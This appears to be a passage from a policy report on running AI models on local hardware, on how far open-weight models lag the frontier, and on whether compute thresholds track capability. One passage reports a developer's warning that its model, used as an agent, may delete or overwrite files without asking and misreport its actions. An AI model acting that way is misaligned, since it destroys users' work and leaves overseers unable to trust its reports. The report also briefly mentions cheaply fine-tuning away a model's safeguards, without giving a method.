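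Converting a model to fewer bits is called quantisation. To get from 16 bits to 4, software typically divides the parameters into small groups, records a scaling factor for each group, and rounds every parameter to one of 16 levels. The scaling factors also need storage, so a 4-bit parameter takes up slightly more than half a byte (Epoch AI's calculation above uses 0.54). At 1 bit there are only two levels, which record little more than whether each parameter was positive or negative.

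Rounding errors can make the model's answers worse. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as common practice and warns that more extreme quantisation tends to reduce quality significantly. The 3.4 GB in the table is therefore only the space a 1-bit model would need, and the model might not be useful at that precision. A developer can avoid the loss from conversion by training the model at low precision. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling 2 Mini, most of whose parameters were 4-bit numbers both during and after training.

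### Speed, and running only part of a model

For a single user, reading the parameters that each token needs from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory read per second ÷ memory read per token

Quantisation helps here as well, since a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. A mixture-of-experts model helps even more, because it uses only a few of its groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters but uses 3.4 billion per token. The machine still has to store all 26.4 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

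If the model is too big for the graphics card's memory, software can keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory or on its solid-state drive, though both are much slower. The table shows the limits on speed at 4 bits, assuming round figures for a well-equipped PC: 1,800 GB per second for the card's memory, 80 for ordinary memory and 7 for the drive.

| Where the parameters are | 27 billion parameters, all used | 3.4 billion used per token |
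|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 130 tokens per second | 1,000 |
| Ordinary memory | 6 | 47 |
| Solid-state drive | 0.5 | 4 |

Real speeds are usually lower than those in the table, especially in the top right corner, where arithmetic and other work take up more of the time. But the table shows why mixture-of-experts models matter so much for modest hardware. In ordinary memory, a conventional ("dense") model slows to about reading pace, while the mixture-of-experts model remains fast enough for most purposes.

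Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters but worse than dense models with the same total, so they are less capable for a given amount of memory. Someone with a fast graphics card and little memory may therefore prefer a dense model, while someone with plenty of slow memory may prefer a mixture of experts.

### Three machines in late 2026

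Recent releases show what these techniques make possible. The figures below come from Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026), the electronics site Hackaday, and Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Hardware | Reported speed | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | MacBook Pro | Built a simple game in a few minutes | 48.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark |
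| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, run with Strata | 125 billion | Gaming PC: 12 GB card, 32 GB of ordinary memory | 50–90 tokens per second | Useful on code, unreliable on facts |
| Muse Spark Open | 800 billion | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each | None | Ahead of Kimi K3 on agent tasks, in Meta's tests |

Inkling 2 Mini loops through its middle layers three times for each token, reusing the same parameters, which adds arithmetic but takes no extra memory. In the developer's tests, a version without loops needed 7.5% less computation to train but 140% more when running to match the looped one. To make the model small, Thinking Machines removed two-thirds of its experts during training, then trained it further on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model. The game, a flight simulator, came from a demonstration on an aeroplane with the laptop offline.

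Strata, a hobbyist's project, uses the graphics card as a cache. At 4 bits per parameter, a 125-billion-parameter model would fill about 62 GB, five times what the card can hold. The model has 24,576 small experts and, by Hackaday's account, needs only ten for each token. Strata keeps the most frequently used experts on the card, the complete set in ordinary memory, and a 29 GB lookup table on the drive. It also uses speculative decoding. The speeds are reported by the project itself and depend on the level of quantisation.

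Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, needs about 1,000 GB of memory, enough for 800 billion parameters at 8 bits each with some left for the cache. Apple's Mac Studio suits it because the processor and graphics unit share one large pool of memory. Engadget estimated that an alternative set-up of four machines with 256 GB each would cost roughly $38,000. Few hobbyists would pay that, but many companies and public bodies could.

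Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes software that slowly runs a 1,500 GB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. Users who can wait long enough for an answer face hardly any minimum hardware requirement.

### How far behind is a gaming card?

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on a gaming graphics card were behind the best models of any kind. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the top card, and at 40 billion once the RTX 5090, priced under $2,500, had replaced that card. For each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores over time in each group, then calculated the average distance between the two lines.

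| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, the science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science questions in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% the following July.

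Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. Consistent with this, the lag was longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions to train for. But LM Arena is also an imperfect measure, since users may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Small models were catching up on LM Arena too, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

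The study counted only models that fit entirely on the card, which excludes set-ups like Strata. Epoch AI expects that accepting the slower speed or lower quality of such methods would shorten the lag modestly. The lag would be longer for tasks that exceed the study's 8,000-token limit, because they leave room on the card only for a smaller model.

The data end in August 2025. A year later, the best small models looked even closer to the large ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, scored one point higher.

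Artificial Analysis then changed the index, and by November the same Qwen model scored 20, according to *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*, a report on the Belarusian technology site kv.by. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, at 65 and the much larger open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Qwen 3.8 27B went from five points behind Kimi K3 in August to 27 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Part of that gap is due to the newer Kimi model being better, but Qwen's 32-point fall must come mostly from the change in the tests. The 6-to-12-month lag therefore applies to a particular set of benchmarks, and small models may be considerably further behind on others.

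### How far behind are open-weight models of any size?

A person who can afford more than a gaming card can choose from more models, and the lag is shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it averaged three months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. The score gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

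As with small models, the measured lag depends on the test. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. These figures measure the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because they are more contaminated, or because developers adjust their models until the public scores improve. Hosting may also explain some of the difference, because testers often send private questions to outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. Even so, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

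The latest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models on an Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. Raschka matched each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag for these leading releases has stayed within roughly two to six months, with no obvious trend.

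An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and the lag has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack and defence skills, which governments watch closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the lag as six to seven months.

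A regulator can use these lags to estimate how soon the weights of a comparable model will become public, but not everyone will be able to run it. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion parameters and needs nearly 380 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so the longer lag for small models is the relevant one for someone with an ordinary gaming PC.

### What misuse would require

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, examined whether limits on large amounts of compute could prevent misuse of small models. He first measured how quickly the model size needed for a given score was falling. He collected the scores and sizes of more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and averaged six benchmarks for each. The size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, halving every three and a half months.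 The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so this mostly describes 2024. The 35% score was also well below the leaderboard's maximum of 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

He then estimated the computing power that various harmful digital campaigns would need, basing their scale on historical cases. He measured how much load generating text, images and audio put on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Because the size of a campaign and the choice of model are uncertain, he repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions. Ten V100s provided more computing power than the upper estimate for every campaign. At the time of writing, they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, and US export controls didn't cover them.

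These estimates cover only computing power. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for all the campaigns he studied, though he expects they soon will be. He also measured ordinary uses of AI, such as transcribing customer service calls and predicting protein structures, and found that each took more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore also prevent much legitimate work.

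### What local hardware still does badly

Long agent tasks are the clearest weakness. An early error can spoil everything that follows, so small differences in reliability add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the chance is about 36%. Two models with similar scores on short questions can therefore differ greatly on long tasks.

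The laptop tests in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* fit this pattern. They ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory. Each model passed between 80 and 84 of 87 mostly short checks, but the smallest, the only one to attempt the agent tasks, completed just three of six. Letting it reason first raised that to five. Reasoning didn't always help. The largest model wrote ten out of ten working functions in 51 seconds without it, but only five out of ten in 14 minutes with it. The samples are small, and the laptop was busy with other work. But according to kv.by, Thinking Machines warns of similar problems with Inkling 2 Mini, which may get stuck in loops, overwrite or delete files without asking, and misreport what it has done when used as an agent. The company recommends running it in an isolated environment with a limit on the number of steps.

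Long tasks also take time and memory. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on a very high reasoning setting, wrote about 78,000 tokens for each task in its index. A PC generating 50 to 90 tokens per second would take 14 to 26 minutes to write that many. A dense model running in ordinary memory at 6 tokens per second would take more than three and a half hours. The cache grows as the model writes, and according to kv.by, a Mac with 32 GB may not have room for the million tokens that Inkling 2 Mini can in principle handle.

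Serving many people at once is even harder, because each user needs a separate cache. In the laptop tests, dividing a window of 16,384 tokens among four users left each with 4,096, or a few pages of text. Several people can share a machine if their requests are short, and Thinking Machines had one offline MacBook control all 20 characters in a simulated town. But the machine's total output is limited, and a method like Strata's may lose some of its speed when different users need different experts. A company with thousands of customers would still need data-centre chips or a very large number of PCs.

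Small models also store fewer facts. A few billion parameters can hold only a limited number, and techniques that improve reasoning don't remove that limit. When Artificial Analysis tested factual knowledge, Inkling, the larger model, answered 40% of the questions correctly, and Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, answered 31%. Artificial Analysis calls that drop typical for models with fewer total parameters. Laptop models are about a tenth the size of Inkling Small. Even the 125-billion-parameter model on the gaming PC mixed up Hackaday's founder and writers when Hackaday asked it about the site, and more reasoning only changed which facts it got wrong.

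A model can compensate by looking things up. In the laptop tests, each of the three Gemma models correctly decided when to call an outside tool in at least 13 of 14 cases. When asked for the latest version of a software package, one model looked it up in the package registry and reported it correctly. Without an internet connection, a model can look up only reference material already stored on the computer.

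## Does training compute still predict what a model can do?

At any given date, the models trained with the most compute are still, on the whole, the most capable. But a fixed number of training operations has become a weak guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. They improve their algorithms, train models on the outputs of stronger ones, add reinforcement learning after pre-training, and let finished models work longer on each question. Legislators can offset some of these changes by moving the threshold or counting more kinds of compute, but other changes don't show up in any count of training operations.

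### Better algorithms

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It also cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the fall at the top of that range. It is hard to measure over several years, because models soon reach full marks on most benchmarks. The group therefore placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that:

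score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope of the curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The group fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. A second method gave an estimate of ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold.

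A compute threshold becomes outdated much sooner at the high end of that range than at the low end. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in 3.3 years if training efficiency doubles each year, but in only 15 months if it improves sixfold each year.

The improvement may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments with tiny models, trained with around 10^15 FLOP. At that scale, a set of innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with an older design called the LSTM. At the scale of 2023 models, switching from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, would alone have cut it by a factor of 352. That figure is extrapolated over a ten-million-fold range of compute, but if it is roughly right, much of the historical progress came from a single change,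 and large developers gained far more from it than small ones.

In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI accepted that periodically updating a compute threshold could deal with algorithmic progress in pre-training if nothing else were changing.

### Who gains from efficiency?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examined what happens when everyone's training becomes more efficient. They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

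performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Together they have two effects:

- **Access effect:** reaching a given performance takes less money, so more actors can do it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
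- **Performance effect:** a given amount of money buys higher performance, so the actors with the most money can go further than before.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of large investors and then spread. If a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large company will be the first to train a model with some new capability as efficiency improves. The smaller firm will get there later and the individual later still, and by then the large company will have advanced further. Their curves are conceptual, so the argument supports a prediction about the order in which developers gain a capability, but not about when they gain it.

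In practice, large companies also raise their budgets and keep some of their algorithms secret, which widens their lead. The lead narrows when a company publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them, because others can then skip the training.

The lead also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget buys almost nothing there. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They start from a scaling law for the loss, or prediction error, of a model trained with C operations:

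loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Under these assumptions, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.7 changes as follows.

| Year | Leader's spending | Leader's loss above the floor | Small developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
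|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. Under an older, flatter scaling law, it peaks after about ten years. People who only run models catch up sooner. If running a model gets ten times cheaper, a user can afford to run one ten times larger, which would normally take about a hundred times as much compute to train.

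*Meek Models* itself reports mixed evidence. Among models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best one was catching up with the overall leader on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by parameter count instead, the gap was constant or growing. They also doubt that their equation applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating human text, or to contests in which a small advantage decides the winner.

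### What would settle the disagreement?

The two papers agree that capabilities spread but disagree about whether the leader's advantage eventually stops mattering. The answer depends partly on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

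The gap between a small model and a large one can narrow on a test while widening on long tasks. With the exponent above, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, and a thousandfold advantage in compute cuts errors by a factor of about three. Suppose the small model gets 10% of steps wrong and the large one 3.4%, and some years later these rates have fallen to 1% and 0.34%. The gap on a test has shrunk from 6.6 percentage points to 0.7. But on a task of 100 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, both models nearly always failed at the earlier rates, while at the later ones the small model succeeds 37% of the time and the large one 71%.

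Fogelson and colleagues expect small models to catch up in some fields and large ones to stay ahead in others. To identify those fields, researchers would have to track over several years how well models trained on a fixed budget compare with the frontier, using a measure that can keep rising, such as the length of task a model can complete. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about a field, the large models' advantage should stop making a practical difference there. If the performance effect dominates, small models will match earlier frontier models, while the current leaders complete work that small models can't. The comparison should exclude distilled models, because a small developer who copies from the leader hasn't caught up independently.

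No such clean test is available, but results for open-weight models tentatively suggest a lasting advantage. These models have lagged the frontier by about two to six months since 2024, with no clear trend. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete. Their fitted relationship implies that a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third as long as a frontier model can, and that this ratio stays the same if the lag does. The small Qwen model also fits this pattern, since it fell well behind larger models when Artificial Analysis revised its index. The open-weight results are only indirect evidence about small budgets, because the leading open-weight developers have also been spending more.

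### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Epoch AI's article identifies three problems with compute-based policies that moving the threshold won't fix. Some operations add much more capability than others, developers use compute in ways that the rules leave out, and a model's abilities in use depend on its tools and how long it runs as well as on its training.

Compute spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model more than the same amount spent on pre-training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI believes was based on GPT-4o, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less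 than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Some of the improvement came from o1's longer answers, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example. Its score on a mathematics exam rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

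Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10% for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but the model may reason far better than one trained with the same total and no reinforcement learning.

Defenders of thresholds usually point out that they can include compute used for reinforcement learning, as the EU and California already do. Counting this compute also works better as the amounts grow. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast has to slow once it takes up much of a developer's budget, but by then reinforcement learning adds enough compute to push many models over the threshold. Thresholds are therefore most likely to miss capability gains from reinforcement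 learning while it still uses little compute. A simple sum also treats all operations as equal, and researchers don't yet know how to weight them.

Compute thresholds would fail if developers kept reusing old pre-trained models and improving them with extra training that used little compute, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Capabilities could then rise while total compute barely changed. The experts saw no sign of this in 2025, since training runs were still growing quickly.

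### Copying from stronger models

A distilled model is trained using another model, its "teacher", so much of the compute behind its abilities went into training the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured performance and took 3% as much compute to train. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reviews distillation and related methods and estimates that they can cut training compute about tenfold. A company could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it private, and sell a distilled model of similar ability trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training, so the distilled model would be at half the EU threshold.

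Developers can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute compared with starting from scratch. The EU's cumulative count would probably include both the original and the additional training, but the total would still be lower than for an equally capable model trained from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways for compute thresholds to account for distillation. A distilled model could be subject to the same duties as any teacher above the threshold, or its own threshold could be ten times lower, which in the EU would be 10^24 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above it by the end of 2024, though that number has surely grown since.

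Both remedies require the regulator to know about the teacher. That's feasible when one company owns both models and reports honestly, but harder when a developer trains on text from someone else's model. Microsoft's phi-4, for example, learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which is much less compute than training a model like GPT-4o would take.

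### More computation for each answer

Inference scaling needs no further training. A user can have a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many attempts and keep the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts improved results as much as five times the training compute.

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could break training-compute thresholds altogether. Earlier research suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often worth a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. From this he derives a rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude:

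effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos give more cautious estimates of how much training compute inference can replace. On most tasks, two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance usually stops improving. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace three to four of training compute.

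Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, normally uses around 10^11 FLOP of inference compute per request. If the user increases that by three orders of magnitude, to 10^14, the model should perform about as well on most tasks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. (In their own example, they go up to 10^15 but count that as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.) The table extends the case to larger amounts.

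| Extra inference compute | Equivalent training compute, Ord's rule | Most tasks, Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 1.3 × 10^26 | About 10^26 | No figure |
| 10,000× | 6 × 10^26 | Still about 10^26 | No figure |
| 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 3 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^28 | Still about 10^26 | 10^27 to 10^28 |

The two methods agree closely at 1,000 times the usual inference. Beyond that, Ord's rule is plausible for mathematics and coding, where software can often check an answer, but it overestimates the benefit of extra inference for most other work. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau, though he expects developers to keep raising it. All these exchange rates come from models released before 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

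Cost also limits inference scaling. If a task normally costs 2 cents, a thousand times the computation costs $20 and a hundred thousand times costs $2,000. Someone looking for one serious flaw in a piece of software might pay that, but a company couldn't spend it on every customer's question. Ord estimates that with a hundredfold increase in inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. Inference scaling therefore makes a small model more dangerous on a few valuable tasks without giving its owner the same ability at scale.

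Tools cause a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Code improves a Claude model's programming without adding to its training compute, by giving the model access to files, software and databases.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting inference towards the threshold by converting the extra inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. Ord objects that the law would then regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model would be below the threshold for a user who wants quick answers and above it for one who leaves it running overnight, and the developer can't know in advance which users it will have. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long inference. This could be checked before release, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. Ansari notes that even the most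 detailed technical defence of the EU's approach treats enforcing inference rules as an open problem.

Later training runs have weakened part of Ord's argument. He wrote when reports suggested that pre-training had stalled at about the scale of GPT-4, the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs have since grown at least tenfold, so growth in inference compute has added to growth in training compute rather than replacing it.

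### Is the relationship too unstable to use?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a broader criticism. Legal thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because they use measures with a direct and well-established link to harm, such as babies' birth weight. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy paper based on her work, describes the relationship between compute, capability and risk in AI as "uncertain and complex". Better data and new designs can improve a model without more compute, and on some tasks performance even falls as training compute rises. The paper also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

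These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Parameter count doesn't measure compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more text. The winning models were also usually newer. Their success shows that the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time, which is a reason to update a threshold, but compute may still make a difference among models released around the same time.

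Hooker's point is stronger for individual abilities. Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, concede that compute predicts average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any one of them. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after specialised training that added about 2% to its compute. Regulators are mostly worried about particular abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, so predicting the average well may not be enough.

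Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, replies that a threshold is only a first filter. Without one, a regulator would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models, most of them harmless, and small companies would suffer most. The article adds that regulators can raise the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous, and that it could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference.

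This is a convincing reply to the claim that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it doesn't address dangerous models that the filter misses. Cohere also warns that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to keep their models below it, and the techniques described above are the obvious way to do so.

### Counting compute and updating the threshold

To keep the EU's measure of training compute usable, Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of that computation.

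Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate text that a developer could reuse to train other models. The Commission's guidelines are stricter and count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. For distillation, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher model for the student's training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer merges several models into one, they would count only the largest model's compute. They admit that this could let a developer hide some compute.

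They would also have developers estimate the total in two ways, from the hardware and from the parameters, and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In 23 cases, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. A legal threshold is therefore less precise than it looks, though an error of this size matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

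A more questionable proposal would exempt developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 17% of its combined training compute, so the exemption could cover the phase that transformed its abilities.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought it should select the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability as it gets cheaper. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and a regulator could hardly examine 2,000 models closely.

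The EU's threshold still appears to be 10^25, the figure given in both Ansari's September 2026 paper and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from October 2026. Even the recommended threshold would already be going out of date if training compute has continued to grow fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that was right at 10^26 in mid-2025 would need to be about 10^27 by the end of 2026 to select a similar group of models.

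### Does the measure still find the frontier?

Training compute still predicts what a model can do, provided that the threshold is kept up to date. Efficiency gains help the largest developers too, and they have reinvested their savings in bigger training runs. Epoch AI criticises the measure but expects new capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. A company that distils its products from a huge private model still has to train that model, so a rule that covers private models would apply to the company even if its products fall below the threshold.

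The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the frontier, because many models well behind it now exceed that number. The Commission has the power to change the number. A deeper problem would arise if a developer reached the frontier with a modest training run and a lot of inference or clever post-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, and defines frontier systems by their performance instead. Compute thresholds are closer to that definition if regulators count all training compute, as the EU does.

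Algorithmic progress could also make training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, and warned that thresholds would be much harder to manage if this reversed. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year, slightly faster than the fivefold growth in compute. The estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out a reversal.

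### Does it find every dangerous model?

Training compute no longer predicts what a model can do, and frequently updating a compute threshold can't fix this, because a single threshold can't both cover a dangerous capability and select frontier models. The threshold would have to fall by perhaps a factor of six each year to keep covering the capability, but rise about fivefold each year to keep selecting frontier models. After two years, the two ideal thresholds would be about 900 times apart.

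Some dangerous models may not need much compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. AlphaFold's training compute was a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for biological models.

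People can also make a model more dangerous after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Changes like this use almost no compute. Gomes adds that many open-weight models small enough to run locally may fall below the thresholds for the strictest duties, so their developers might not have had to test them for dangerous capabilities.

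The threshold can provide some warning. If a dangerous ability appears first in a very large model, and the regulator has that model tested, governments and companies can prepare before cheaper models catch up. On recent evidence, catching up takes a few months for the best open-weight models and perhaps a year or more for models that run on a gaming PC. The EU can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed what it can do.

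## Do chip thresholds measure the capacity to run models?

Export controls have mostly measured a chip's arithmetic speed, which is a better guide to how fast the chip can train a model than to how fast it can run one. Generating an answer depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory and how well it works with the chips around it. Nvidia could therefore sell a chip in China that had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but could generate answers about 20% faster than the H100. Since 2025 the US government has also considered memory, but recent measurements suggest that no single figure on a chip's specification sheet predicts how many users it can serve.

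### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens in parallel. The chip spends most of its time calculating, so its arithmetic speed determines how fast prefill runs. Prefill also fills the key-value cache.

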